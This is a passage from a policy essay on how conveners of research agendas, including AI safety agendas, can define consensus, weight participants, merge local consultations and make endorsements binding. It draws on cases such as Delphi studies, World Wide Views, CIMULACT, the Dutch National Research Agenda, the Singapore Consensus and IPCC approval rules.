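A convener that wants to report consensus needs a rule for recognising it. In 2024, for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues invited 203 experts to take part in a study of European AI governance, and 29 answered at least one of two rounds. They called agreement high if 80% of respondents chose the same answer or one next to it, medium at 70% and low at 60%.

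The study was a policy Delphi, a variant meant to map disagreement rather than produce a single group view. It therefore let new people join in the second round and did not show the panel the full results of the first. Only 12 people answered both rounds. This design brought in more views, but it means we can't tell from the second round whether anyone changed their mind after hearing the others.

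With so few respondents, one answer can change the consensus label. Exactly 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues report this as high consensus, but one fewer objector would have made it medium. Eleven of 19 respondents (58%) agreed that the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI, which counts as no consensus but would have been low consensus with one more supporter.

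Combining neighbouring answers can also make opinion look more settled than it is. Forty-one percent of the panel thought safety concerns were unlikely to lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models within a few years, and another 41% were neutral. Ojanen and colleagues record this as high consensus on "neutral to unlikely", although half of the people counted in it took no side.

When participants drop out between rounds, a topic can reach consensus without anyone changing their mind. For example, if consensus requires 80% support, a topic backed by 14 of 20 experts (70%) falls short. If four of the six opponents then drop out, support rises to 14 of 16 (88%) and the topic passes. Speed and Metwally report that some Delphi studies have lost more than 90% of their participants. Conveners should therefore publish the first-round ratings of those who left, so readers can see whether they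 were mostly dissenters.

Saeri and colleagues set a stricter rule for consensus on their vulnerability and responsibility questions, requiring at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median, the middle answer. The paper's methods section also requires more than 60% of answers to fall exactly on the median, but its supplement gives this threshold as more than 50%, so a result of 55% would meet only the supplement's version.

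The usual thresholds of 70% to 80% are arbitrary, as Speed and Metwally note, but a convener that fixes the threshold beforehand can't adjust it to suit the results. The convener should also consider whether it needs an exact ranking. Some respondents told Ojanen and colleagues that many options seemed equally important and were hard to rank, so the second round had no ranking questions. For a research agenda, a few broad priority bands may describe expert opinion better than a ranking from 1 to 76.

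### Facilitated agreement

A facilitator begins by asking each participant for a view and the reasons for it. She groups the reasons and checks whether people have understood the question in the same way. She then proposes wording and asks those who objected whether they can now accept it.

Speed and Metwally wrote rules for classifying the result. In a strong consensus, at least 75% of participants are on the same side for shared reasons. An operational consensus needs 67% to 74%, with only minor reservations among the rest. In a conditional consensus, participants score a statement differently, but their reasons show that they agree on when it holds. If the reasons conflict, the facilitator records divergence.

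In the example of seven 5s and three 1s, 70% of the experts support the topic. The facilitator might learn that the three objectors think $10 million is too little to achieve anything. If all ten agree that the topic deserves funding at $100 million, she can record a conditional consensus, which gives a funder more information than the mean of 3.8. If the three instead think the research rests on a mistaken theory, no condition will win their agreement, and she should report the split.

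A facilitator who wants agreement may word a statement so that the disputed point becomes a condition. For example, everyone can accept that research on deceptive AI matters "if future systems deceive their developers". But if the experts disagree about whether such deception is likely, their apparent consensus gives a funder no guidance.

Speed and Metwally report consensus on more than 90% of items in two panels of six senior experts on exercise training. But a single facilitator made the final decision when apparently opposed views seemed reconcilable, so the figure partly reflects that person's judgement. The experts also rated training advice, which may be easier to qualify with conditions than a choice between research programmes. A convener that uses this method should publish the original ratings and reasons next to the agreed text, and let objectors confirm that the text represents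 their views fairly.

### How much each rater counts

None of these methods settles how much weight each person's opinion should have. In the second round of the European study, only one of the 19 respondents was from industry, so the high consensus against self-regulation came almost entirely from people outside the companies concerned. Ojanen and colleagues caution readers about the low number.

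The opposite imbalance can occur when companies send many people. Suppose 40 raters from industry and ten from civil society score two research topics.

| Topic | Industry mean (40 raters) | Civil society mean (10 raters) | Counting heads | Weighting groups equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.10 | 3.5 |
| Y | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.02 | 4.2 |

If the convener weights every rater equally, X wins by 4.10 to 4.02, because industry supplies 80% of the raters. If the convener gives each group half the weight, Y wins by 4.2 to 3.5 on the same ratings. X wins only if industry has at least 77% of the weight, so if seven of the 40 industry raters had not taken part and the group means had stayed the same, Y would have won even with every rater weighted equally.

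Counting every rater equally gives the 40 industry raters more combined weight than the ten civil society raters. Those numbers may reflect who could afford to attend or whom the convener knew. Equal group weights remove that effect, but they give each civil society rater four times the influence of each industry rater. They also require the convener to define the groups. If it divided industry into chip makers, model developers, cloud providers and software firms, with the same mean scores in each, industry would have four of the five groups and X would win again.

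Giving every group equal weight works badly when some groups are very small. In the European study's second round, it would have given one industry respondent as much influence as all seven people from NGOs and think tanks. A convener could set a minimum group size, recruit until each group reaches it, and report the views of any group that falls short without including them in the combined score.

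The weights can also differ by question, so that affected people's ratings count for more on importance and specialists' ratings count for more on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues asked the same respondents both questions and weighted every rating equally, which in practice let technical researchers decide how much the harms mattered as well as how to reduce them.

Whatever rule it chooses, the convener should publish each group's scores separately. In the example, a funder that wants broad support could then see that both groups rate Y fairly highly but are divided over X. A single ranking still requires weights, and choosing them, like allocating seats, means deciding how much each group's views should count. The convener should fix and publish the weights and the definition of each group before anyone submits a rating, because afterwards it will know which rule puts X first.

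## Running one consultation in many places

A convener who gathers views in several cities or countries must again decide how much each opinion counts. Local sessions bring in people who could never travel to a single meeting, but someone then has to combine many sets of results into one agenda. A consultation is decentralised if several hosts run it and no single body is in charge. Most real examples are only partly decentralised, because a central body still makes some of the decisions.

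### One proposal in three designs

Suppose a bank clerk at a workshop in Lagos proposes research on detecting cloned voices over poor phone lines, because fraudsters have been imitating her customers' relatives. Her proposal can be lost at different stages, depending on how the convener has organised the consultation.

With identical sessions, every site uses the same background material and votes on the same questions, and the convener pools the votes. If the ballot offers five topics and the clerk's proposal isn't among them, it won't appear in the results even if she persuades everyone at her table.

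With merged agendas, each site writes its own list of priorities, and a central group then combines the lists. Participants in Lagos can rank voice fraud first, but the central group might drop any topic that only one site raised. It might also file voice fraud under "detecting AI-generated media", and researchers could then study that topic for years using high-quality video without ever testing a phone call.

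With a circulated draft, the centre writes the text and sends it to the sites for comment. If the draft has a section on fraud, the clerk only needs to ask for a sentence about phone calls. The local host has to include her comment in the summary, and the writers then have to accept it. If the draft has no section on fraud, she has to ask for a new one after the writers have settled the structure, and they are much less likely to agree.

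### Identical sessions in 76 countries

World Wide Views is the best-known use of identical sessions. The Danish Board of Technology developed it to bring ordinary citizens' opinions into UN negotiations and first ran it in 2009. The third round took place on 6 June 2015, before the Paris climate conference. The Danish Board of Technology Foundation's *World Wide Views on Climate and Energy* (2015) reports 97 debates in 76 countries with around 10,000 participants.

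Local organisers were supposed to recruit about 100 people who reflected their country's or region's population. Participants received a 32-page booklet, watched short videos and talked at tables of five to eight. They then voted anonymously on 34 questions, five of them about the event itself. Climate experts, industry groups and civil society had helped choose the questions, and the organisers had tested them on small groups in Japan, the US, France and Uganda. Staff put each site's votes online immediately, and anyone can still download them.

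Merging the results therefore preserved the votes but lost most of the reasons behind them. *World Wide Views Initiative* (Goldschmidt and Scheel, 2016) evaluated the event with a survey of 1,645 participants at 18 of the sites. Satisfaction was high, but "a relevant proportion" reported that the results left out essential contributions to the discussions. Goldschmidt and Scheel suggest that each site also submit written recommendations or an explanation of its votes. The organisers later made a further selection at a workshop in Copenhagen, which picked 12 key findings for policymakers.

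Organisers of the 2009 round had already objected to the uniform format. Einsiedel (2013), in *Communities of fate and the challenges of international public participation*, describes how her Canadian team asked to add national material to the background document and a session on Canadian issues. The Danish Board refused because it wanted results it could compare across countries. The Canadians held their session anyway, after the common programme, and participants said their government was doing too little about climate change. Hardly any other team ran a local session, so nobody could compare that answer with opinion elsewhere. Half of the dozen project managers Einsiedel interviewed found the strict uniformity contentious, and one said people felt they were "being put in a foreign strait-jacket".

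A convener of an AI safety agenda would face the same choice. Only a common ballot can show whether participants in Lagos and Toronto rank the same topics differently, but it won't reveal a topic its writers have never heard of.

### From 179 visions to 23 topics

CIMULACT, a project that the European Commission funded from 2015 to 2018, used both merged agendas and a circulated draft. It aimed to turn citizens' hopes for the future into topics for Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme. In *Report on the impact of the project*, Hebáková, Ratinger and colleagues (2018) list who took part at each step.

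| Date | Result | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 to January 2016 | 179 visions of a desirable future | More than 1,000 citizens in 30 countries |
| February 2016 | 26 social needs, later merged into 12 | 26 project partners, 11 outside experts and some "creative thinkers" |
| April 2016 | 48 research scenarios | About 100 citizens, experts and project partners |
| August to October 2016 | Comments and ratings on the scenarios | 977 people at national workshops and 3,458 online |
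| November 2016 | 48 suggested topics | The core project partners |
| December 2016 | 23 final topics | 46 project partners, 11 experts, two advisers and 16 Commission officials |

Citizens wrote the visions and came back twice to work on the scenarios, which is more than most consultations allow. But no citizens are listed among the participants in the last step, which reduced 48 topics to 23. By then, their descriptions of lives people would like to lead had also become research topics, each with a challenge, a scope and an expected impact. Translating one into the other takes a specialist, and citizens who disliked the result could object during the national workshops or online, but not once the final conference had begun.

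Hebáková and colleagues then compared the 23 topics with the Horizon 2020 programme for 2018 to 2020. They found that 15 (65%) overlapped with topics in the programme, but none matched its section on secure societies. They caution that an overlap doesn't prove that officials used the citizens' work, since the Commission might have chosen the same subjects anyway. The comparison also starts from the final topics, so it doesn't show how many of the original 179 visions survived.

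Hebáková and colleagues sent a survey on the use of CIMULACT's results to 215 Commission officials, and 23 completed it. They also interviewed five officials, three of whom had attended the final conference. According to the interviews, some CIMULACT topics led to a specific funding call or part of one. Officials also used the results to justify parts of a programme they were already writing. This is evidence of influence, but it comes from a few people close to the project, and Hebáková and colleagues worked for one of the project's partners. They concluded that such a project should deliver its results more than a year before the programme comes out, whereas CIMULACT delivered its topics ten months before.

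### Grouping 11,700 Dutch questions

The Dutch National Research Agenda used one website instead of many sites, but its organisers faced the same task as a convener merging local agendas. In April 2015 they invited everyone in the Netherlands to "ask a scientist a question" and received 11,700 questions, 7,080 from individuals and 4,620 from organisations and groups. The Dutch National Research Agenda Steering Committee's *From Vision for Science to Dutch National Research Agenda in 365 days* gives an unusually frank account of what happened next.

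The organisers had planned to assess every question, but there were too many. They used software to sort the questions into clusters, which five juries then reorganised into 248, each with one overarching question. About 900 people discussed the clusters at three conferences in June, and the juries cut the number to 195. The Steering Committee wanted no more than 150, so a writing group made up mainly of its secretariat's staff reduced them to 140. Each of the 140 represents about 84 submitted questions on average.

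The juries followed three rules. Researchers had to be able to study the question within ten years, the question had to be challenging and ground-breaking, and the country needed either a prominent research group to take it on or convincing arguments for creating one. The last rule favours subjects in which a country is already strong. Under a similar rule, the clerk's proposal would do better in a country with a good speech laboratory than in one without, even if the second country suffered more fraud.

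Scientific institutions and employers' federations controlled the process. When critics pointed out that the Steering Committee did not represent civil society well enough, the organisers set up a separate advisory group rather than add civil society members to the committee. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, also reports concerns about bias in the questions, which came from people who chose to submit them.

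The organisers kept nearly all the questions in some form, largely because they put off choosing between them. The ministers had expected a small number of priority themes. They got 140 questions and 16 "routes" linking related questions, and the number of routes later grew to 25. The Steering Committee explains that the organisations involved could not have agreed on a selection in the time left and, with no new money expected, had little incentive to try. One of the committee's working principles was that nobody who submitted a question should come away disappointed.

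Funding for the agenda came later. *Erasmus Magazine's 32 million for Dutch National Research Agenda* reports an early government grant of €32 million. In 2018 the research council NWO took over the agenda, which now has a budget of €130 million a year, according to Research Professional News' *The Dutch Research Agenda incorporates thousands of questions submitted by the public*. Because the list is so broad, whoever awards the grants makes most of the real choices.

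The Dutch organisers linked the original questions to the 140 that replaced them in the digital version of their agenda, a practice any convener could copy. People who submitted a question can see where it went, and can object if, for example, a question about phone fraud appears under a heading they would never have chosen.

### Local consultations on AI

Before the 2025 Singapore Consensus was revised, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub invited a local audience to discuss it at a workshop in Singapore, with support from the government agency IMDA. The published edition served as a kind of draft for comment. On the event page for *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, the hosts asked what had changed since 2025, which priorities were still urgent, what the list had overlooked and what the next edition should emphasise.

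The hosts invited researchers, policy specialists, people from industry, ethicists and "concerned stakeholders" working on AI, and did not require them to know the document. The hosts had to approve each registration. The page shows 38 people as "going", which counts registrations, not attendance.

The page said that participants could influence priorities that would guide funding and policy worldwide, but it did not explain how their suggestions would reach the writers. Suggestions could have reached them through Concordia AI and IMDA, which both had staff on the secretariat of the 2026 edition. But without the 2026 draft and comments, outsiders can't tell whether a suggestion from the workshop changed the text. One meeting in the convener's city also does little to widen the geographical range of opinion. Putting the same questions to groups in Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta would have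 been a better test of what the list had missed.

The UN consulted more widely before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, though about a meeting and not a research agenda. The co-chairs invited written submissions and held virtual and in-person consultations. Tim Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces many of the questions, along with answers he prepared for two groups that promote public participation. The form had questions about what would make the meeting a success, which voices were missing from discussions of AI governance and what format the meeting should take. Respondents could also pick up to four priorities from themes that the General Assembly had already set, and then suggest anything the themes left out, which could include a proposal like the clerk's.

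The draft agenda and structure were already public when Davies answered, so he limited his suggestions on format to what would fit within them. He asked for exhibition space for the results of earlier public dialogues and live video links to citizens' meetings elsewhere. For later years, he proposed citizens' assemblies around the world that would discuss questions from one Dialogue and report to the next. He also wanted a way to track how public contributions had shaped the discussions. This would need the kind of comment log that the Singapore organisers did not publish. According to his notes in *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, he shared his speaking slot at one of the spoken consultations with a researcher from the University of Sheffield.

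A smaller British exercise seems to have had a clearer effect. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned a toolkit for teachers to run classroom discussions about generative AI. More than 1,000 students took part over six weeks, and many stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. Davies, whose organisation Connected by Data worked on the project, reports that it led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. The department both commissioned the discussions and controlled the standards, whereas a single body rarely does both for an international research agenda.

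None of the AI safety agendas described so far came from a fully decentralised process. In Singapore, San Francisco and the survey of 105 research areas, a central group decided the scope and wrote the text or the list of options. The Global South network sets its own priorities, but it has not merged them with anyone else's. A fully decentralised agenda would need sites that choose their own questions and then agree on a common text.

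### Counting places and people

A convener who merges results has to decide how much weight to give each place. CIMULACT took six visions from every country except Ireland, which produced five, so Malta contributed as many as Germany. This protects small countries, but it gives each of their citizens far more influence than citizens of large countries have.

The 2015 World Wide Views results show how much the choice of how to weight countries can matter. When participants voted on whether the world should keep looking for new fossil fuels, 72% in Canada wanted to stop all exploration, compared with 27% in China. The average is 49% if the two countries count equally, but 28% if they are weighted by population, at about 36 million and 1.4 billion.

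Weighting by population gives very small samples enormous influence, even though it looks more democratic. The Chinese percentages are consistent with a total of 99 voters, each of whom would represent about 14 million people. If the organisers happened to recruit an unusual group, weighting by population would magnify the error. Goldschmidt and Scheel consider 100 people far too few to represent a country, and they found that some sites had no participants from certain age groups.

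Results from a single site can misrepresent the country. Einsiedel reports that at India's two meetings in 2009, about 30% of participants in Delhi were very concerned about climate change, compared with 83% in Bangalore. The cities may really have differed, or the organisers may have recruited differently. If a convener publishes only the national average of about 57%, readers can't see the gap or ask what caused it.

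For a research agenda, weighting sites by population makes sense only for judgements about how much harms matter, and only where each site has drawn its participants at random from the population. Specialists are not a sample of their country, so weighting their views by population makes no sense. A convener can instead report how many sites raised a topic and how strongly each supported it.

Another problem is that people who attend several sites are counted more than once. Suppose five sites have 20 participants each, and eight enthusiasts go to all five. All eight support a topic, as do three of the other 12 people at each site. The convener can then announce that the topic won a majority at every site, with 11 of 20 votes. But only 68 different people took part, and 23 of them (34%) supported it.

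Someone can be counted more than once without cheating, because AI safety is a small field and its best-connected members may be invited to every meeting. A convener can give each person one code for all the sites, let them speak at any of them and count their vote only once. The convener should also record employers, since an organisation that sends a different person to each site can have its views counted several times.

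### Who groups the proposals

Grouping proposals can change their ranking, even though it looks like clerical work. Suppose ten sites together propose 12 projects on fraud and eight on biological weapons. If the people merging the lists keep fraud as one group, fraud ranks first. If they split it into voice cloning, fake shops and identity theft, with four projects each, biological weapons rank first. Both groupings are reasonable, and neither alters the submissions.

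In the Dutch and European projects, researchers and project staff did most of the grouping. They had the expertise and were probably conscientious, but they also had views about which research was worth doing. The convener could ask two teams from different sites to group the proposals separately, without seeing which site sent each one. The grouping is probably reliable where the teams agree, and the convener should publish both versions of the rest or ask the people who made those proposals which heading fits.

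Each local proposal should keep a reference number through every round, with a short reason recorded if it is dropped. The sites should see the merged text before publication and have the right to attach a dissent. Checking 20 groups against the original wording might take a local host an afternoon. The clerk in Lagos could point out that "AI-generated media" no longer mentions the phone line, and the writers would have to restore it or explain why they hadn't.

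These rules need to cover proposals that few sites raise. Requiring at least three of ten sites to support a topic would remove eccentric ideas, but it would also remove harms that occur in only one region or language. A separate list of topics raised by a single site would keep such harms visible with little extra work.

### Keeping the agendas separate

A convener could also publish the local agendas without merging them, since the disagreements between them are useful to funders. If participants in Lagos rank voice fraud first and those in Toronto rank loss of control first, a Nigerian research council and a Canadian one can each act on the list closest to its own responsibilities. A merged list might rank both topics third, which would suit neither council.

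Separate agendas also provide better evidence of agreement. If five groups work from the same draft and all endorse tests for dangerous capabilities, the draft may explain the result. Their agreement is more convincing if they start from different material and reach that conclusion independently. This advantage disappears if the same few enthusiasts attend every meeting, or if every group begins with the same international report.

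Some problems do need a common plan. Screening DNA orders in one country achieves little if a buyer can order from another, and five laboratories may waste money by building the same test. If a large funder with a single budget receives five separate agendas, it will have to merge them itself, probably in private and without any of the rules above.

A convener can partly answer this objection by publishing the local agendas in full, with a short index of shared topics. The common plan would cover only work that needs coordination across borders, and everything else would stay with the sites that proposed it. The funder would still have to choose what to fund, but anyone could compare its choices with what each site had asked for.

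## What endorsement commits anyone to

Once the writers have settled an agenda, the convener usually wants names on it. A long list makes the agenda look well supported, but one person listed may have attended only a single meeting, while another has promised to spend public money.

### Five degrees of endorsement

The 2026 Singapore list prioritizes safety tests that still work when an AI model can detect that it is being tested. A laboratory and its staff could support that priority in at least five ways.

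| Degree of endorsement | What happens | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Listing as a participant | A researcher from the laboratory attends the meeting or sends comments | Whether she took part |
| Individual agreement | She confirms that she personally supports the final text | Whether she confirmed it |
| Signature for an organisation | A senior manager declares that the laboratory supports the text | Whether the manager had the authority to sign |
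| Promise to report | The laboratory promises to publish each year what it has done about such tests | Whether the report appears and answers the question |
| Money or adoption as policy | The laboratory sets aside $5 million for the tests, or decides to release no model without them | Whether it spends the money or follows its rule |

Only the last two are binding, in the sense that they oblige the endorser to do something checkable later, whether or not a court would enforce it. A famous laboratory's signature may impress readers more than a small charity's promise to report, but signing alone doesn't commit the laboratory to anything. Organisations can also skip degrees. For example, a funder can pay for work on an agenda it never signed.

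### The names on the Singapore lists

The 2025 Singapore Consensus includes a notice that its contributors spoke only for themselves. The 2026 edition also prints most contributors' employers beside their names, but its contributor list has no such notice. Neither the 2026 edition's account of the process nor its conclusion explains in what capacity people took part.

The omission may be an oversight, and nothing suggests that the organisers meant to claim the support of whole companies. But a reader who sees OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei on the list could now reasonably wonder whether those companies back the text. In both years the organisers also describe some contributors as "representatives from governments and civil society", which adds to the confusion because a representative normally speaks for somebody else.

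The contributors may not have endorsed anything, even as individuals. The organisers describe them as conference participants who contributed, and neither edition's account of the process mentions asking them to approve the final text. A name on either list therefore shows only that the person took part. Before publication, the organisers could have asked each contributor whether they supported the text, supported it with reservations or only wanted their contribution acknowledged, and marked the answer with a single symbol beside each name.

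### What one objector can do

A signature is more informative if the signer could have done something about a passage she disliked. Four well-known bodies give a lone objector very different powers.

The Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 to find out whether AI researchers and companies shared a vision for the technology. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that the organisers surveyed attendees beforehand and revised a draft list of principles. Small groups then rewrote the list, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle. The organisers polled all the attendees on every version and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Gizmodo also reports the 90% rule and describes the discussions as often contentious.

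Each principle at Asilomar needed support from at least 90% of voters, so a lone objector could argue and vote against a principle but not block it. With 100 people voting, blocking it would take 11. The threshold applied to each principle separately, so it doesn't show how many people supported the whole list. If each principle had exactly 90% support, and people's views on one were unrelated to their views on the others, only about 9% would have supported all 23 (0.9^23). The real share was probably much higher, because people who like one such principle tend to like the rest.

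Two people can also support the same sentence for incompatible reasons. One Asilomar principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The Future of Life Institute quotes two computer scientists who signed the principles. Roman Yampolskiy thought people should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Dan Weld agreed with the wording but said it bothered him because he considered the fear of superhuman AI a distraction from job losses and terrorism. A funder who asked them what to study first would probably have received opposite answers.

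Governments on the UN's climate panel can endorse a text in three ways (IPCC, 2013). Approval means they have agreed to the text line by line, as they do for the short summaries for policymakers. Adoption means they have agreed to it section by section, and is used mainly for the longer report that draws several assessments together. Acceptance means they consider a report comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not agreed its wording. After acceptance, authors may make only minor editorial changes and changes needed to match the summary, which they must identify in writing (IPCC, 2021).

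During approval, a single government can hold up a sentence while the meeting looks for wording it can accept. In principle, it can't use this power to contradict the science, because the summary has to be consistent with the full report. If the meeting can't agree, the government can have its view recorded. *Politics of Approval*, a study of these sessions, describes them as governments' last opportunity to control what the text implies, and notes that the final draft often arrives only a day or even an hour beforehand. Individual scientists who reviewed the drafts can't hold up the summary in this way, but the IPCC publishes their comments with the authors' replies.

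The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal membership, so it can't easily hold a vote. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains its alternative, "rough consensus". The chair of a working group asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why. A lone objector has no veto, but the group must consider her objection and give her a reason if it goes ahead anyway. She can appeal if she thinks the chair misjudged the matter.

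Under this rule, the number of people on each side doesn't determine whether the group has consensus. If five engineers warn that a design will clog the network and nobody answers them, the group lacks consensus even if 100 others approve. An objector also gains nothing by recruiting 100 colleagues to repeat a point the group has already answered. Resnick admits that the IETF often falls short of these principles. He also warns against "horse-trading", in which two people drop their objections to each other's proposals and leave both problems unsolved. People writing a research agenda may find this especially tempting, because adding a section for each side takes almost no effort.

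The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It expects a committee to consider everyone's views and try to reconcile them, but doesn't require unanimity. If an objector speaks only for herself, the committee can record her objection and proceed. If she speaks for an important interest, such as patients on a committee about medical devices, the committee's leaders must try to resolve the objection, though they need not succeed.

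For disputes about research methods, the IETF's rule seems best, because specialists can often answer a technical objection with evidence. It works less well for disputes about which harms matter most, because evidence can't settle them. ISO's definition suits those disputes better, because it depends on whether an important interest still objects. But it protects only the interests that the convener invited.

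Approving a whole agenda line by line takes too long. The IPCC allows five to seven working days for governments to approve a summary of five to ten pages and adopt a report of 30 to 50. The 2026 Singapore Consensus has about 40 pages of main text, and its meeting lasted two days. A convener could ask participants to approve a two-page list of priorities line by line and to accept the rest as a whole.

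A research agenda could also list on its first page who wrote it, who commented on it and who agreed to the final wording. The IPCC requires similar labels. When an IPCC working group accepts a report, the cover must carry a notice that the group has "not approved in detail" its contents. The published proceedings of an IPCC workshop must carry a notice that the decision to hold the workshop doesn't imply endorsement of its conclusions.

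### Who could make a binding promise

Funders are the easiest endorsers to hold to a commitment because they can act on much of an agenda without anyone else's permission. A research council might promise to offer 10% of its AI grants over three years for work on the listed problems, and outsiders could check its published calls and awards to see whether it did. The council should promise only to offer the money, because if it had to spend it, it might fund weak proposals.

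A government institute can commit its staff and budget only for as long as ministers don't change them. Employees of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, but being sent to a scientific meeting doesn't give them authority to commit next year's budget. A convener that wants such a commitment has to ask the institute's director, and perhaps the ministry, well before the meeting.

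Companies can provide access to unreleased models and records of how they behave, which most funders can't. The 2026 edition calls for secure access for independent testers and more reporting by the developers of the most advanced systems. A company that promised outside researchers 1,000 hours with each new model before its release might do more for the agenda than one that donated money. Only senior managers could promise this, and they would need to protect trade secrets and security.

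Individual researchers can promise the least, because employers and grants largely determine how they spend their time. They could agree to share data, review proposals or publish failed experiments. Holding them to a topic for years would be a mistake because, as Polanyi argued, scientists need to be free to move to whichever problem has become solvable.

The convener could also make commitments of its own, such as promising to publish a record of endorsers' commitments after a year or to ask absent groups what they would have added. It can make these promises without negotiating with anyone, so it has little excuse for demanding commitments from others while making none itself.

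### Promising to report

Endorsement can include a commitment to report, as it does with the Synthetic Media Framework from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016. The framework gives guidance to organisations that create or distribute AI-generated images, video and sound, or build tools for making them. Following the guidance is voluntary, but supporters submit case studies of how they have applied it. Outsiders can examine these case studies, whereas most endorsements in the field consist of a logo on a web page.

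A case study is still a weak check if the supporter chooses the case, because it will tend to choose a success. A fixed set of questions would be more useful for a research agenda. Each endorser could report how many people worked on each listed problem, how much it spent, what it published and which projects it stopped. Readers could then compare each endorser's report with those of other endorsers and with its own from the year before.

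For *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) interviewed ten policymakers and 13 people from organisations that had taken part in the framework or in an earlier Partnership on AI project on detecting deepfakes. She had worked on both projects. One interviewee from industry thought voluntary commitments didn't motivate any action, though they helped reveal signatories' motives. A policymaker called such commitments "all bogus" because nobody enforces them. Others valued them as a first step that helps organisations agree on norms before governments write rules.

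These opinions come from a small group that Leibowicz did not choose at random, and several people declined interviews because of constraints from their employers. But the industry interviewee's criticism is more telling because someone who had joined a voluntary project might be expected to defend the idea. Supporters of voluntary guidance defended it mainly as preparation for regulation. A research agenda may never lead to regulation, so it needs commitments that work without regulation even more.

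### A pledge that its author withdrew

An organisation can also withdraw a commitment to act. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pledged in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The rewritten policy replaces part of the pledge with commitments to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

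Anthropic wrote the pledge and could rewrite it without anyone else's consent. Funding research would usually cost companies much less than pausing, so they may have less reason to withdraw a promise to fund it. But competition also affects research budgets, because a safety team needs staff and computing power that the company could use to build its next product.

The pledge was at least specific enough for outsiders to see what Anthropic had withdrawn. If the company had promised only to take safety seriously, it could have made the same decision without revising the promise. A convener can't stop an endorser from leaving, but it can make leaving more visible by requiring six months' notice and a published reason, and by keeping the original promise online beside the explanation. A contract with another party, such as a university that has hired staff on the strength of the promise, would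 give the endorser a stronger reason to stay.

### The case for and against binding terms

The main argument for binding terms is that they make endorsements informative. Suppose a convener approaches 100 organisations, of which 20 intend to act on its agenda and 80 like the text but will do nothing. If endorsing requires nothing further, all 100 will sign, but only 20% will act. If endorsers must publish a yearly report, perhaps 18 of the first group and 12 of the second will sign. The list shrinks to 30 organisations, but 60% of them will act.

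The convener has also lost two organisations that intended to act. They may be small charities that can't spare anyone to write a report, in which case the terms have made the agenda less inclusive. The convener could reduce this problem by asking large companies for detailed reports and small groups for a single page. A harder problem is that the convener may prefer 100 names to 30, because most readers will count the names without asking what they mean.

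Binding terms could also lead to vaguer texts. A company's lawyers might accept "developers should support research on tests that models can't recognise" but reject the same sentence with "will fund" in place of "should support". The Asilomar principles were often vague even though they imposed no duties. One is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", with no mention of who should avoid it. Governments at the IPCC argue over the wording of summaries even though approving one doesn't oblige them to cut emissions, and they would presumably fight harder if it did.

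A convener can protect the list of priorities by keeping it separate from the commitments. Participants would settle the list first, and each organisation would then publish a pledge covering the priorities it chose. A company's lawyers could then weaken its pledge but not the list. Organisations would probably choose work they were already doing, so each pledge should state current spending. A laboratory that spends $8 million a year on one priority and pledges $10 million a year has committed an extra $2 million a year.

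A further objection is that binding terms may lock in priorities that soon go out of date. The Singapore organisers revised their list after one year. A funder that had committed five years of funding to the 2025 topics would have had little left for new ones, such as DNA screening. The 2026 edition cites estimates that downloadable models are three to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, so research on keeping a capability out of the wrong hands can become urgent quickly. An industry interviewee told Leibowicz that "locking anybody into a particular approach" makes little sense when the technology keeps changing.

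But some research needs longer commitments. A doctoral student may need four years of funding, and a secure testing centre takes time to build. If every funder can leave after 12 months, few people will start such projects. Binding terms suit a duty to report, which rarely goes out of date because an endorser can always report that it changed direction and why. Promises of money should cover fewer priorities and last as long as the work requires.

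### Adopt or explain, and expiry dates

Under an "adopt or explain" rule, an endorser would either take up each main priority or publish its reason for not doing so. Companies listed on the London Stock Exchange have long followed a similar rule, "comply or explain", for their code of corporate governance. The rule would let organisations sign a research agenda without pretending to agree with all of it. The convener would also learn why endorsers had passed over a priority, which a list of names can't show. If eight of ten funders passed over the same topic because they had received no good proposals, the convener would know that it needed researchers more than another endorsement.

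An organisation can satisfy the rule by saying only "we have other priorities", so the convener should ask what it funded instead and what would change its mind. The convener should also limit the rule to a few priorities. With 50 endorsers and 20 priorities, it could receive up to 1,000 answers, which hardly anyone would read. Five priorities would produce at most 250. Even then, the rule works only if someone reads the explanations and publicly challenges the poor ones.

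Expiry dates deal more directly with outdated endorsements. An endorsement might lapse after two years unless the endorser renewed it, so that people who had changed their minds wouldn't stay listed as supporters of an old agenda. Each endorsement should also refer to a dated edition, because supporting the 2025 Singapore text doesn't mean supporting the 2026 one. Financial commitments could run for longer, with a review halfway through.

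An organisation may be more willing to sign an endorsement that expires, because it knows when it can leave, but it can also leave quietly by not renewing. The convener should publish the names of organisations that don't renew, with any reasons they give. An expiry date doesn't help a company that would keep its promise only if its competitors made the same one. The convener could offer these companies a conditional pledge, in which each of five laboratories agrees to pay $10 million for shared tests once at least four have signed. No laboratory would have to pay alone, and if only three signed, the public would learn which two had refused.

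## How a consultation is captured, and what prevents it

A company can easily keep a promise to fund an agenda that already matches its business plans. Its endorsement is then weak evidence that the agenda is good, and outsiders have reason to ask whether the company shaped the text.

### A test for capture

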